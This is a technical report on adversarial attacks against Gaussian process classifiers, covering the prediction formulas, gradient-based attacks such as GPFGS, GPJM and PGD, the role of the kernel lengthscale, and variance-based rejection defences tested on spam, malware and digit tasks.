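# Adversarial Attacks on Gaussian Process Classifiers and Certified Bounds on Their Predictions

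## Gaussian process classification and the attacker's task

A Gaussian process classifier (GPC) is a machine learning model that assigns each input to a class and gives a probability for that class, along with a variance that grows as the input moves away from the training data. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier gives the wrong class. Such examples exist for most kinds of classifier, and ordinary neural networks often misclassify them with high confidence.

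If an attacker's changes push an input into a region where training data are scarce, the GPC's variance should rise, and a user could decline to act on the prediction. Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues (2017) proposed and tested this hypothesis on spam, malware and handwritten digits in *How Wrong Am I?*. The prediction and its variance have explicit formulas, exact or approximate, which researchers can use both to attack a GPC and to compute guaranteed limits on how far its prediction moves when the input changes.

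### The latent function

A GPC uses a latent function f, an unobserved real-valued function of the input. Large positive values of f favour one class and large negative values the other. Before seeing any data, the modeller places a probability distribution over the possible functions f. This prior is a Gaussian process (GP), which Rasmussen and Williams (2006) define in the chapter *Regression* of the textbook *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*. Under a GP, the values of f at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. A mean function, usually zero, and a covariance function, or kernel, completely determine the process.

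The kernel k(x, x′) gives the prior covariance between the latent values at two inputs. Most of the work on attacking GPCs uses the RBF kernel (radial basis function, also called squared exponential):

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−|x − x′|² / 2ℓ²)

Here s² is the prior variance of f at any single input, and ℓ is the lengthscale, roughly how far an input must move before f can change much. The prior correlation between the values of f at two inputs is 0.61 when they are one lengthscale apart, 0.14 at two and 0.01 at three, so a training point has almost no influence beyond three lengthscales.

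The formulas are simplest in regression, where the training data are real-valued measurements y₁, …, yₙ of f at inputs x₁, …, xₙ, each with independent Gaussian noise of variance σ². Let K be the n × n matrix of covariances between training inputs, and kₓ the vector of covariances between a new input x and each training input. Conditioning the joint Gaussian on the measurements gives another Gaussian for f(x), with a latent mean and a latent variance:

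m(x) = kₓᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

v(x) = k(x, x) − kₓᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ kₓ

The mean is a weighted sum of kernels, m(x) = Σᵢ tᵢ k(x, xᵢ), with weights t = (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y. With an RBF kernel, each training point contributes a smooth bump, upward if its weight is positive and downward if it is negative. The variance is the prior value k(x, x) minus the uncertainty about f(x) that nearby training inputs remove. Far from all training inputs, kₓ approaches zero, so the mean returns to zero and the variance to s².

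Rasmussen and Williams point out that the measurements y do not appear in the variance formula, which matters a good deal for security. The variance depends only on where the training inputs lie and on the kernel's settings, so two neighbouring training points with contradictory values reduce it exactly as much as two that agree. The lengthscale ℓ has a strong effect. In an example where the data came from a GP with ℓ = 1, predictions with ℓ = 0.3 had error bars that widened rapidly just outside the data points, while predictions with ℓ = 3 varied slowly and left most of the variation to be explained as noise. Modellers usually choose ℓ, s² and σ² by maximising the marginal likelihood, the probability that the model gives to the training data after averaging over f. This criterion rewards fit to the data and has no term for the model's behaviour under attack.

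### From the latent function to a class probability

A link function turns latent values into probabilities. The two common choices are the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ) and the probit Φ(λf), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal and λ > 0 sets the steepness. They are similar near zero but differ in the tails, where the probit penalises a badly misclassified training point more heavily. Since f(x) is uncertain, the class probability is the average of the link function over the Gaussian for f(x).

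With the probit this average has a closed form, and a short argument shows why. Φ(λf) is the probability that f plus Gaussian noise of variance 1/λ² comes out positive. If f(x) is Gaussian with mean m(x) and variance v(x), the noisy sum is Gaussian with the same mean and variance v(x) + 1/λ². The probability that it exceeds zero is therefore

π(x) = Φ( m(x) / √(1/λ² + v(x)) )

The logistic link needs a numerical integral instead, though the result behaves similarly.

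The variance thus pulls the probability towards one half. With λ = 1, a latent mean of 2 gives a probability of 0.98 if the variance is zero and 0.84 if the variance is 3. The variance cannot move the probability across one half, because which side π(x) falls on depends only on the sign of m(x). An attacker who only wants the wrong label from a two-class GPC can therefore ignore the variance and try to change the sign of the mean. With three or more classes, the model has one latent function for each class. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes* (Patanè, Blaas and colleagues, 2021) notes that the variance can then change the decision as well.

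### Approximate posteriors and inducing points

The regression formulas do not apply directly to classification, because class labels are not noisy measurements of f. A label of +1 only makes negative values of f at that input less plausible. Kuss and Rasmussen (2005), in *Assessing Approximate Inference for Binary Gaussian Process Classification*, describe each label as softly cutting away the half of latent space with the wrong sign. The resulting distribution is skewed and has no closed form, and its peak stays near the origin while most of its mass lies further out. It is usually approximated by a Gaussian. The Laplace approximation, which Williams and Barber (1998) applied to GPCs in *Bayesian Classification With Gaussian Processes*, finds the peak by Newton's method and takes the covariance from the curvature there. Expectation propagation (EP) replaces the likelihood of each label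 with a Gaussian factor and adjusts the factors one at a time, so that the mean and variance of each latent value match those obtained with the true likelihood for that label. Because Laplace centres its Gaussian on the peak, it underestimates the size of the latent values, and Kuss and Rasmussen found that this makes its predictions overly cautious. Nickisch and Rasmussen (2008), in *Approximations for Binary Gaussian Process Classification*, measured the error on a problem with two training points, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one distribution is from another). The divergence was 0.557 for Laplace and 0.118 for EP, which to three decimals equals that of the best possible Gaussian. They recommend EP in nearly all cases where computing resources allow it.

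The Laplace and EP approximations keep the form of the regression prediction formulas. The mean is a weighted sum of kernels, and the variance is k(x, x) − kₓᵀ S kₓ for some matrix S. In regression, S is (K + σ²I)⁻¹; under Laplace or EP, it is (K + W⁻¹)⁻¹, where W is a diagonal matrix that gives each label its own effective noise level. Unlike in regression, the labels can affect the variance, but only through W. A method that attacks or bounds the mean and variance formulas therefore works for either approximation.

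Large training sets are also a difficulty, because factorising the n × n matrix takes time proportional to n³. Neal (1997) put the practical limit for exact computation at about a thousand cases. Better computers have since raised that limit considerably, but the cubic growth remains. Sparse approximations reduce the time to the order of nu² by representing the full training set with u inputs, called inducing points, where u is far smaller than n. In a robotics example with 44,484 training cases, Rasmussen and Williams used an approximation built on 4,096 of them. Inducing points need not be training inputs. Smith, Grosse and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Vulnerability Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification*, place them by gradient ascent on the marginal likelihood. The variance in a sparse model roughly measures distance from the inducing points, so a region with plenty of data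 but no inducing point nearby can look emptier than it is.

### A model with two training points

The worked examples throughout this report use a small model with one input dimension and two training inputs, −1 with label −1 and +1 with label +1. The kernel is RBF with lengthscale 1 and prior variance 1, the noise variance is 0.1, and λ = 1. The model treats the labels as noisy measurements of f, which avoids approximating the posterior. Nickisch and Rasmussen call this shortcut label regression.

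The covariance between the two training inputs is e⁻² = 0.135, so K + σ²I has 1.1 on the diagonal and 0.135 off it. By symmetry the two weights are equal and opposite, with size 1/(1.1 − 0.135) = 1.037, and the latent mean is

m(x) = 1.037 · [k(x, 1) − k(x, −1)]

The last column of the table gives the predictive entropy, −Σ π log₂ π summed over the two classes.

| x | Latent mean | Latent variance | Probability of class +1 | Predictive entropy (bits) |
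|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.896 | 0.091 | 0.805 | 0.71 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.404 | 0.500 | 1.00 |
| −1 | −0.896 | 0.091 | 0.195 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.012 | 1.000 | 0.503 | 1.00 |

The shortcut makes the two-point model more certain near its data than a real GPC with these settings. With a probit likelihood and the Laplace approximation, the same two points give a variance of 0.65 at x = 1 and a probability of 0.64, because a single label gives much less information about f than a measurement with noise 0.1 would. The curves still have similar shapes, and the examples rely on those shapes.

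### Confidence, variance and entropy

Writers on this subject use "uncertainty" for several quantities that can conflict. Confidence is the predicted probability of the chosen class. Latent variance is v(x), and "uncertainty" means latent variance from here on unless otherwise stated. Predictive entropy is largest when all classes are equally likely and zero when one class is certain. With two classes it depends only on the confidence, but with more classes it also depends on how the remaining probability is spread.

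In the table, x = 0 and x = 4 both have a confidence of about one half and an entropy of 1 bit. But x = 0 lies between two training points with opposite labels, while x = 4 lies three lengthscales from the nearest data. Only the variance distinguishes them, at 0.40 for x = 0 and 1.00 for x = 4. Conversely, changing the label at −1 from −1 to +1 leaves the variance at x = 0 at exactly 0.40 but raises the latent mean there from 0 to 0.98 and the probability from 0.50 to 0.80. Defences based on entropy and defences based on variance will therefore reject different inputs, and evidence about one does not apply to the other.

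Variance may not expose an attack. As an attacker moves the input left from x = 1, the variance rises from 0.09 to 0.40 at the decision boundary, then falls back to 0.09 at x = −1, where the classifier predicts the opposite class with the same confidence as at the start. This proves little in one dimension, since an input at −1 is a typical member of the other class. For images or emails, the question is whether an attacker can reach a low-variance region of the other class with a change that a person would not notice or would consider irrelevant.

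### What the attacker knows, wants and may change

The attacker starts from an input x₀ that the classifier labels correctly and looks for a changed input x that it labels wrongly. How hard this is depends on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the whole model, which for a GPC includes the training inputs or the inducing points, because the prediction formulas contain them. This attacker can compute m(x), v(x) and their slopes at any input, and Grosse and colleagues derived attacks that use the slope of the latent mean. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the adversarial example on a substitute, such as a neural network trained on similar data, and relies on it to fool the target too. Grosse and colleagues also tested GPCs on examples they had built on neural networks and on support vector machines, another family of classifier. An attacker of either kind may also know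 the defence and use an adaptive attack, which takes into account the check that the input must pass, such as a limit on the variance.

The attacker's goal can also vary. The weakest goal is any change of class. Smith and colleagues argue that the serious threat is a confident misclassification, where the attack turns a confident prediction of one class into a confident prediction of the other. A self-driving car that is 55% sure of a green light should stop anyway, so the dangerous case is a move from 99% red to 99% green. The threshold for confidence has to suit the model, however. In the two-point model, the probability of class +1 never exceeds 0.81, so a fixed threshold of 0.95 would make the model look invulnerable only because it never predicts class +1 with that much confidence.

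Norms measure the size of a change. Let δ = x − x₀ be the perturbation:

- The L0 norm counts how many features of the input changed at all. (Mathematicians would object that it is not strictly a norm.)
- The L2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length of δ.
- The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single feature.

The L0, L2 and L∞ norms rank perturbations differently. In an image of 784 pixels with values between 0 and 1, shifting every pixel by 0.1 gives an L∞ norm of 0.1, an L2 norm of 2.8 and an L0 norm of 784. Turning one black pixel white gives 1 on all three. Researchers often choose L2 or L∞ to approximate whether people would notice a change. Smith and colleagues prefer L0 because they think the norm should also reflect how much of the input an attacker can physically reach. This is often a small part, as with stickers on a road sign.

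A norm and a budget define the perturbation region T, the set of inputs the attacker may choose from. Patanè and colleagues allow any closed and bounded set that contains x₀. An L∞ budget gives a box, the easiest shape to work with. An L2 budget gives a ball, which smaller boxes can cover. An L0 budget of three pixels on a 784-pixel image gives a separate box for each choice of three pixels, about 80 million in all. Patanè and colleagues count any point in T as a successful attack if its predicted class differs from the prediction at x₀. This definition doesn't require a true label, and it coincides with misclassification whenever the prediction at x₀ is correct and the true class stays the same throughout T.

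For the two-point model with x₀ = 1 and a budget of 0.5, T is the interval from 0.5 to 1.5. The prediction range is the minimum and maximum probability of class +1 on T, which are 0.70, at the left end, and 0.81, slightly to the right of the training point. Both values are above one half, so T contains no adversarial example. One appears only once the budget exceeds 1. In one dimension, plotting the probability over T is enough to check this. With 784 pixels, a grid of two values per pixel has 2⁷⁸⁴ points, and an attack that finds no adversarial example in T may have missed one. Certificates, which prove that the class is the same at every point of T, have to come from bounds on m(x) and v(x) over the whole region.

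## Attacks that follow the gradient of the latent function

The simplest white-box attacks on GPCs move the features in whichever direction lowers the score of the current class. They need only the gradient of the latent mean, which has an explicit formula.

### The gradient of the latent mean

The attacked input x enters the latent mean, Σᵢ tᵢ k(x, xᵢ), only through the kernel values. Grosse and colleagues therefore use the chain rule. The derivative of m with respect to the kernel value k(x, xᵢ) is the weight tᵢ, a constant once training is over. For the RBF kernel, the gradient of that kernel value with respect to the input is (xᵢ − x) k(x, xᵢ) / ℓ². Multiplying the two and adding up over the training points gives

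∇m(x) = (1/ℓ²) Σᵢ tᵢ k(x, xᵢ) (xᵢ − x)

Each training point adds one vector to this sum. The vector points towards the training point if the point's weight is positive and away from it if the weight is negative. Its length depends on the distance r to the training point through the factor r exp(−r²/2ℓ²). This factor is zero at the training point, largest at a distance of one lengthscale, and about 5% of that maximum at three lengthscales.

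Grosse and colleagues compute the weights as K⁻¹y, without a noise term. If two training inputs are identical, K has two identical rows and therefore no inverse. Duplicates occur easily when the features are sparse, as in malware data. For such data they use a pseudo-inverse, which inverts K only along the directions where inversion is possible. Adding a noise variance to the diagonal of K would also remove the problem.

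### What the mean leaves out

An attacker might prefer the gradient of the class probability itself, which also takes the variance into account. With the probit link, writing s for √(1/λ² + v(x)) and φ for the standard normal density, it is

∇π = φ(m/s) · ( ∇m/s − m∇v/2s³ )

The latent mean m is zero on the decision boundary, so the variance term vanishes and the two gradients point the same way. Elsewhere, the variance term pushes the attack towards inputs with higher variance, but raising the variance cannot change the predicted class when there are only two classes. Grosse and colleagues therefore use the mean alone. They add that an attack needs only the signs of the gradient's components or their ranking by size.

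In the two-point model, the latent mean can even be a better guide than the probability. The probability peaks at x = 1.13, before the mean peaks at x = 1.20, because the variance is already rising there. An attacker who starts between these peaks and follows the probability downhill moves right, into empty space, while one who follows the mean downhill moves left, towards the boundary.

An attacker who follows the gradient of the latent mean does not control how confident the classifier will be in the wrong class or how large the latent variance will be at the changed input. A check on the variance may therefore catch the attack.

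### Changing every feature, or one at a time

Grosse and colleagues adapted two attacks on neural networks to GPCs. GPFGS is the GPC version of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every feature by the same amount ε in a single step. Let c be the current class, +1 or −1. The changed input is

x* = x − c · ε · sign(∇m(x))

where the sign function acts on each feature separately. The factor c makes the step oppose the current class. The published pseudocode lacks it and always adds ε · sign(∇m(x)), which raises the latent mean. That is right for an input of class −1, but it pushes an input of class +1 further into its own class.

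GPFGS uses the sign of the gradient because the L∞ budget limits the change to each feature separately. For a small perturbation δ, the latent mean m changes by approximately the sum of each feature's gradient component times its change. If no feature may change by more than ε, this sum is most negative when every feature changes by ε in the direction opposite to its gradient component. GPFGS is therefore the best attack on a linear approximation of m, and it works well only where that approximation is accurate over the whole step.

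GPJM, the GPC version of the Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA), tries to change as few features as possible, which suits an L0 budget:

1. Compute ∇m at the current version of the input.
2. Set the components of all features already changed to zero, so that the attack cannot choose them again.
3. Pick the feature with the largest remaining component in absolute value.
4. Move that feature to an extreme value, in the direction that opposes the current class.
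5. Stop if the predicted class has changed. Give up if the number of changed features exceeds a preset limit. Otherwise return to step 1.

The pseudocode for step 4 sets the feature to +1 or −1 according to the sign of the gradient, so it needs the same correction for the current class as GPFGS. For pixels between 0 and 1, an implementation would use 0 instead of −1. GPJM is greedy, so it never undoes a change and does not search for pairs of features that matter only in combination.

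Successful attacks of this kind changed few features on average. They altered 2.76 of 784 pixels to make GPCs confuse handwritten 3s and 8s, and 1.47 pixels for 1s and 9s. They altered 2.02 of 1,223 features for malicious PDF files and 6.85 of 57 for spam. These averages cover only the inputs that the classifier misclassified after the attack. The corresponding attack on ordinary neural networks changed 1.13 pixels for 3s and 8s, 1.85 pixels for 1s and 9s, and 3.79 features for spam. The GPCs were therefore somewhat harder to fool on 3s and 8s and on spam, but not on 1s and 9s.

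Small signed steps fooled the classifiers much less often. At ε = 0.01 or below, the classifiers still labeled more than 90% of the changed inputs correctly on most tasks, and more than 80% on spam. The attacks that most often fooled the GP-based classifiers in this study used Carlini and Wagner's method, which searches for the smallest L2 change that flips the class. These attacks did not use a GP's gradient, and they worked best when the attacker ran the search on a neural network trained to imitate a GP model.

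Signed steps also work with other kernels, since only the kernel's derivative changes. Waegemans (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Gaussian Processes*, applied FGSM to a GP whose kernel comes from a convolutional neural network with infinitely many channels. On handwritten digits, this GP resisted the attack better than an ordinary convolutional network but required much more computation. A single step is a weak test, and resistance to it may not extend to attacks that recompute the gradient after each of several steps.

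### Repeating the step

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to update the attack's direction as it proceeds. It takes a short signed step, moves the result back to the nearest point of the perturbation region T if it has left T, recomputes the gradient there, and repeats. When T is a box, the projection clips each feature to its permitted range. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library of attacks and defences, can run PGD on two-class GPCs built with the GPy package, with any GPy kernel.

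The benefit of repeating the gradient step depends on how curved the model is. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) compares an iterated attack with a one-step attack on two Bayesian models that are not GPs. In linear regression, where the predictive mean has the same gradient everywhere, one step did about as well as many for L2 budgets up to 0.3. On a small Bayesian neural network that predicts wine quality, the iterated attack reached its target with a budget of 0.5, while the one-step attack needed a larger budget and gave less stable results. The paper's method is more general than GPFGS. It can shift any average over the predictive distribution, or bring the whole distribution close to one the attacker chooses, and it only needs samples from the model. For a GPC with a probit link, sampling is unnecessary because the class probability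 and its gradient have closed forms.

### Where the gradient points the wrong way

GPFGS and PGD rely on the assumption that lowering the current class's score moves the input towards the other class. This may not hold with an RBF kernel, because the latent mean also falls when the input moves away from all the data. The table shows where a full GPFGS step leads from three inputs that the two-point model assigns to class +1, if the attacker may move each input by up to 2.

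| Starting point | Slope of latent mean | Point reached | Probability of class +1 there | Probability of class +1 at the other end of T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.96 | −1.5 | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.28 | −1 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| 1.5 | −0.34 | 3.5 | 0.51 | 0.30 |

The attack succeeds from 0.5 and 1 but fails from 1.5. The slope at 1.5 is negative, so the attacker moves right and reaches 3.5, where the probability is 0.51 and the class has not changed. Moving the same distance left would have reached an adversarial example at −0.5, where the probability is 0.30. The attack fails because the latent mean peaks at 1.20. An attacker who starts to the right of the peak follows the slope away from both the only positive training point and the negative one.

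PGD with small steps also ends at 3.5, since the slope stays negative all the way. A larger budget would not help either, because the latent mean is positive for every x above zero and only approaches zero as x grows. The slope also flattens, from −0.11 at 3.5 to −0.001 at 5. An attack with signed steps keeps moving because its step size does not depend on the size of the slope, but one with steps proportional to the gradient almost stops.

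A notebook for the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, *Gaussian Process Classification with GPy*, shows the same failure in two dimensions. It trains a GPC on 100 points from two interlocking half-moons, with the lengthscale fixed at 0.4, and runs PGD with a budget of 0.5 and a step of 0.2. Many attacks fail because the gradient leads them away from the boundary into regions where the prediction is no better than a default.

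Restarting PGD from random points in T can help. For x₀ = 1.5, T is the interval from −0.5 to 3.5, and a uniformly random start falls to the left of the peak 42% of the time, which lets PGD find the adversarial example. Ten restarts would all fail only about 0.4% of the time. In hundreds of dimensions, the share of useful starting points could be far smaller. A white-box attacker also has the training inputs and could move the input towards the nearest one from the other class. Smith and colleagues instead use a search over pixels. Because a gradient attack can miss an adversarial example that exists, its failure on an RBF model is weak evidence of robustness.

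### The effect of the lengthscale

The lengthscale determines where the gradient leads an attacker away from the decision boundary. In the two-point model, an attacker starting at x = 1.5 moves toward the boundary only if the lengthscale is above 1.37. By symmetry, the boundary stays at x = 0 for every lengthscale, so shortening the lengthscale below 1.37 makes the gradient attack fail without moving the nearest adversarial example.

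Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, found such a threshold in experiments. They attacked support vector machines with RBF kernels, whose score is also a weighted sum of kernels plus a constant. In a two-dimensional example, two machines with lengthscales of about 0.07 and 0.007 both classified the test data perfectly. Attacks that reached the first machine's boundary either moved away from the second's or took far more steps to reach it. On two datasets of handwritten digits and one of spam, a small increase in the lengthscale could sharply raise the share of attacks that flipped the class within 30 steps.

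Han and Rubinstein conclude that carefully shortening the lengthscale makes the classifier more robust to gradient descent without reducing its accuracy. This result is specific to gradient descent, which, as they note, makes an input less like its original class without necessarily making it more like another. For problems with several classes, they propose following the gradient of the ratio between the current class's score and the target's, so that a step that lowers both scores equally makes no progress. This attack succeeded more often, which suggests that some of the apparent robustness came from the weakness of the original method.

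In *Killing Four Birds with one Gaussian Process*, Grosse, Smith and Backes (2018) studied the lengthscale in GPCs. On each of eight two-class tasks, they trained one GPC with a short lengthscale and one with a long lengthscale, chosen so that both had similar accuracy on unmodified data. The tasks covered malware, spam, forged banknotes, handwritten digits and photographed house numbers, with 500 to 1,500 training inputs each. For example, the lengthscales for 1s and 9s were 1 and 8, with accuracies of 98.3% and 99.5%. For spam they were 0.3 and 5, with accuracies of 91.7% and 90.2%. They then tested both GPCs on adversarial examples made by attacking neural networks, a linear support vector machine, and a substitute GPC, using GPFGS and GPJM for the substitute GPC.

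They found that the better lengthscale depended on the attack, although they had expected the long one to do better because a flatter function needs a larger perturbation for the same change in output. The short lengthscale classified more examples correctly when the attack changed every feature by more than 0.01, while the long one did better against highly optimised attacks such as Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack. The paper's text and the caption of its main figure are inconsistent about which sign in the plot favours which lengthscale, so this paragraph follows the written results, which the paper repeats in its conclusion.

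The size of the step relative to the lengthscale may explain this pattern. Shifting all 784 pixels by 0.1 moves an image by an L2 distance of 2.8. With a lengthscale of 8, that is about a third of a lengthscale, so the linear approximation behind the step is still good. With a lengthscale of 1, it is nearly three lengthscales, and the step can carry the image far from the training data, as in the move from 1.5 to 3.5. The classifier may still give the original class a probability of 0.51 there, which the experiment counts as a correct classification. An optimised attack takes much smaller steps and can exploit the irregular boundary that a short lengthscale produces. Grosse, Smith and Backes illustrate both cases on the half-moon data. A single large step overshoots the other class but still succeeds against the classifier with a long lengthscale, because that classifier extrapolates confidently.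 When the lengthscale is short, a path of several small steps crosses the boundary at a nearby point.

They also let the GPCs reject inputs with a latent mean of zero, which are those far from all training data. This made no difference with long lengthscales and mostly helped with short ones. On the Android malware task, however, it lowered the short-lengthscale GPC's accuracy on unmodified apps from 94% to 54.4%, which suggests that the GPC had been giving some 40% of them a default label that was usually correct.

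*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) compares gradient attacks on image classifiers with SPSA, which estimates the slope from pairs of nearby function values. The gradient attacks were PGD and AutoPGD, a version that chooses its own step sizes. One of the models attacked, kernel ridge regression, predicts with exactly the latent mean formula of label regression, so an attack on it is also an attack on a GP's mean. If the models' gradients were useless to an attacker, SPSA should reduce accuracy more than the gradient attacks do. For support vector machines with an RBF kernel on pictures of clothing, at an L∞ budget of 8/255, accuracy was 51% under PGD and 77% under SPSA. Gradient attacks were also stronger against the other RBF models, so the gradients are clearly useful on these data when lengthscales are chosen for accuracy.

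The comparison would not reveal the failure in the two-point model, though, because from x = 1.5 SPSA would estimate the same negative slope and also go right. The comparison can detect gradients that are noisy or numerically useless, but not accurate gradients that lead away from the boundary. The accuracies under attack that Yadav and colleagues report are therefore upper limits on the true figures. This matters most for their most striking result, on handwritten Japanese characters with a budget of 40/255, where an RBF model trained with the logistic loss kept 73.4% accuracy, against 12.5% for ridge regression with the same type of kernel. The logistic model is closer to a GPC, since the Laplace approximation with a logistic link finds the posterior's peak by minimising the same kind of loss.

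They state in the main text that shorter lengthscales are more robust, but their detailed results support this mainly for the Laplacian kernel, which falls off exponentially with distance. For the RBF kernel, the effect is not monotonic and depends on the dataset. These results agree better with the mixed findings of Grosse, Smith and Backes than with a general rule.

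## Rejecting inputs with unusual uncertainty

An attack that fools a GPC may still be detectable from the latent variance. Grosse and colleagues expected this because they thought adversarial examples would follow a different distribution from ordinary inputs and so lie further from the training data.

Related evidence came from RBF networks, whose units respond strongly only to inputs near a stored centre. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) describes an attack that changed every pixel by 0.25 and made such a network misclassify 55.4% of handwritten digits. The network's confidence in its mistakes averaged 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unmodified digits. *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited* (2018) placed RBF units at the end of a deep network and found that a rejection threshold made it resistant to several attacks, with a small loss of accuracy.

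In the two-point model, a step from x = 1 to x = −0.2 flips the class and raises the variance from 0.09 to 0.37. If ordinary inputs all lie within 0.5 of a training point, their variance stays between 0.09 and 0.29, so rejecting inputs outside that range catches this attack. But a step to −0.6 gives a variance of 0.20, which passes the check. The check works only if attackers stop soon after crossing the boundary, in the gap between the classes.

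### The 95% rule and its cost

Grosse and colleagues computed the latent variance of unmodified test inputs, took the interval that covers 95% of the distribution, and rejected any input whose variance fell outside it. They did the same with the latent mean, so the rule also rejects inputs with an unusually low variance or an extreme mean. They presented the rule as a first step and did not tune it.

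The rule wrongly rejected 10.95% of unmodified inputs on the malware task, 8.86% on 1s and 9s, 8.11% on spam and 0.4% on 3s and 8s. On malware, the GPC misclassified only 0.8% of unmodified files, so the rule would reject about 14 unmodified files for each one the GPC misclassifies. Two intervals that each cover exactly 95% of the test inputs would together reject between 5% and 10% of them. The rates for malware and for 3s and 8s fall outside that range, so the intervals probably came from a fitted distribution or from other data.

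A stricter rule would reject more attacks, but the classifier would label fewer inputs. Grosse, Smith and Backes worked out the extreme case, a classifier that labels only inputs within a fixed radius of a training point and rejects all others. If the ball around each training point contains inputs of only one true class, no adversarial example can exist. A GP behaves this way only if no input is similar to two training points at once. The kernel matrix is then the identity, and the model has memorised its training points without learning any relation between them. Any GP that generalises must classify some inputs outside the balls, where the guarantee does not apply.

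### Four tasks and two models

The experiment covered four two-class tasks. The malware data had 439,563 PDF files with 1,223 yes-or-no features, and the spam data had 4,601 emails with 57 features. About 40% of the emails were spam, but only about 7.5% of the PDF files were malicious, so a classifier that labeled every file harmless would be about 92.5% accurate. The other two tasks were telling 3s from 8s and 1s from 9s in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

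Grosse and colleagues trained a GPC with an RBF kernel and the Laplace approximation on each task. Its accuracy was 99.2% on malware, 92.7% on spam, 94.4% on 3s versus 8s, and 99.6% on 1s versus 9s. They also trained a Gaussian process latent variable model, which ignores the labels. It gives each input a position in a 6-dimensional space (32-dimensional for spam) and uses a GP to map positions back to inputs. A support vector machine then classifies the positions, with accuracies of 98.2%, 91.8%, 97.6% and 99.3% on the same tasks.

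They attacked the GPC directly with GPFGS and GPJM. They also transferred attacks from an ordinary neural network, a linear support vector machine, and neural networks trained to imitate either the latent variable model or a linear support vector machine in a hidden layer. The attacks included signed steps of 0.001 to 0.4, attacks that change only a few features, and Carlini and Wagner's attacks for the L0, L2 and L∞ norms.

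### Results by task

The rule worked best on spam. It rejected at least 96% of the attacks that change few features and at least 88% of those with signed steps of 0.2 or more. It rejected almost none of Carlini and Wagner's L2 attacks, and it rejected their L0 and L∞ attacks about as often as it rejected unmodified emails.

On 1s and 9s, the rule rejected 6–31% of the few-feature attacks, depending on the model the attacker used to build them. It rejected 5–32% of the signed-step attacks at a step of 0.2 and 48–100% at 0.4.

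On 3s and 8s, the rejection rate never exceeded 5% and was usually zero. On malware, the rule rejected every type of attack less often than it rejected unmodified files, and the rate fell to zero for large steps.

These rates cover all the inputs the attacks produced, including those the GPC still classified correctly. The appendix reports the GPC's accuracy on the attacked inputs separately, and combining the two figures gives a lower bound on the share of inputs that fool the GPC and also pass the check. If 93% of inputs fool the GPC and the rule rejects 6%, the bound is 87%. The table gives this bound for a selection of attacks. "Imitation network" means the neural network that imitates the latent variable model.

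| Task | Attack | Built on | GPC still correct | Rejected | Fooled the GPC and passed (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Few features | Neural network | 5.8% | 100% | 0% |
| Spam | Signed step of 0.1 | Neural network | 7.0% | 5.9% | 87% |
| Spam | Signed step of 0.2 | Neural network | 5.7% | 100% | 0% |
| Spam | L2 | Imitation network | 62.2% | 0% | 38% |
| 1s and 9s | Few features | Neural network | 99.6% | 31.3% | 0% |
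| 1s and 9s | L2 | Imitation network | 56.6% | 0% | 43% |
| 3s and 8s | L2 | Imitation network | 53.2% | 0% | 47% |
| Malware | Few features | GPC | 67.5% | 0% | 33% |

Even on spam, where the rule worked best, an attacker could get past it by halving the step from 0.2 to 0.1, which fooled the GPC almost as often. On 1s and 9s, nearly a third of the few-feature attacks built on the neural network triggered the rule, but almost none had fooled the GPC, so these rejections prevented very few errors. The low rejection rates on malware often did little harm because all the attacks except GPJM left the GPC's accuracy at about 95% or higher.

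Some of the attacks are also questionable. On 1s and 9s, the GPC's accuracy was exactly 51.0% at GPFGS steps of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, while its latent values became more extreme. The class sign missing from the published pseudocode would produce this result, since about half of the inputs already belonged to the class that the attack moves them towards. At a step of 0.4, the rule rejected all of these inputs, including those the attack had pushed deeper into their own class. The attacks built on the linear support vector machine also look wrong, because every model classified only about half of them correctly on both digit tasks, even at a step of 0.001, which is too small to have had that effect.

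### Whether the variance rose

The rejection rates combine the checks on the mean and the variance. The appendix gives averages of the GPC's latent values in two tables. The text describes these as the latent mean and the latent variance, but the captions label them differently. In the table that should hold the variance, the malware value falls from 0.055 for unmodified files to about 10⁻¹⁶¹ for the largest GPFGS step. The latent variance of an RBF model cannot fall like this, because it returns to its prior value far from the data. Both tables look like statistics of the latent mean, so the published figures give no direct evidence that the GPC's variance rises under attack.

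If the other table holds the average absolute latent mean, as described in the text, then this average rose on spam from 3.5 to 17.6 under signed steps of 0.2 computed using the neural network. The rule may therefore have rejected these emails because their latent means were unusually extreme, which is not the effect the hypothesis predicts.

On malware, GPJM lowered the average from 0.31 to 0.0015, and the rule rejected none of the results. An interval rule can easily miss inputs far from the training data, because their latent mean is near zero, between the typical values of the two classes, and their variance is near its maximum, the prior variance. If a few percent of unmodified inputs have a variance that high, the interval's upper limit equals the maximum and no input can exceed it.

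The average for unmodified 3s and 8s was about 10⁻⁸, so the GPC gave nearly every digit a probability of almost exactly one half. Its 94.4% accuracy depended on the sign of a tiny number. A training point about six lengthscales away has a kernel value of this size, which suggests that the lengthscale was far too short. Almost every unmodified digit already looked far from the training data, so this task provides little evidence of how the rule would work on a well-fitted model.

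A test on many inputs could detect that an average has dropped from 0.31 to 0.0015 even if no single value is unusual. *USAD* (2026) describes a detector of this kind for neural networks that compares the spread of a set of queries in the network's feature space with the spread of clean data. Such a test needs several attacked inputs and may not help against an attacker who needs only one.

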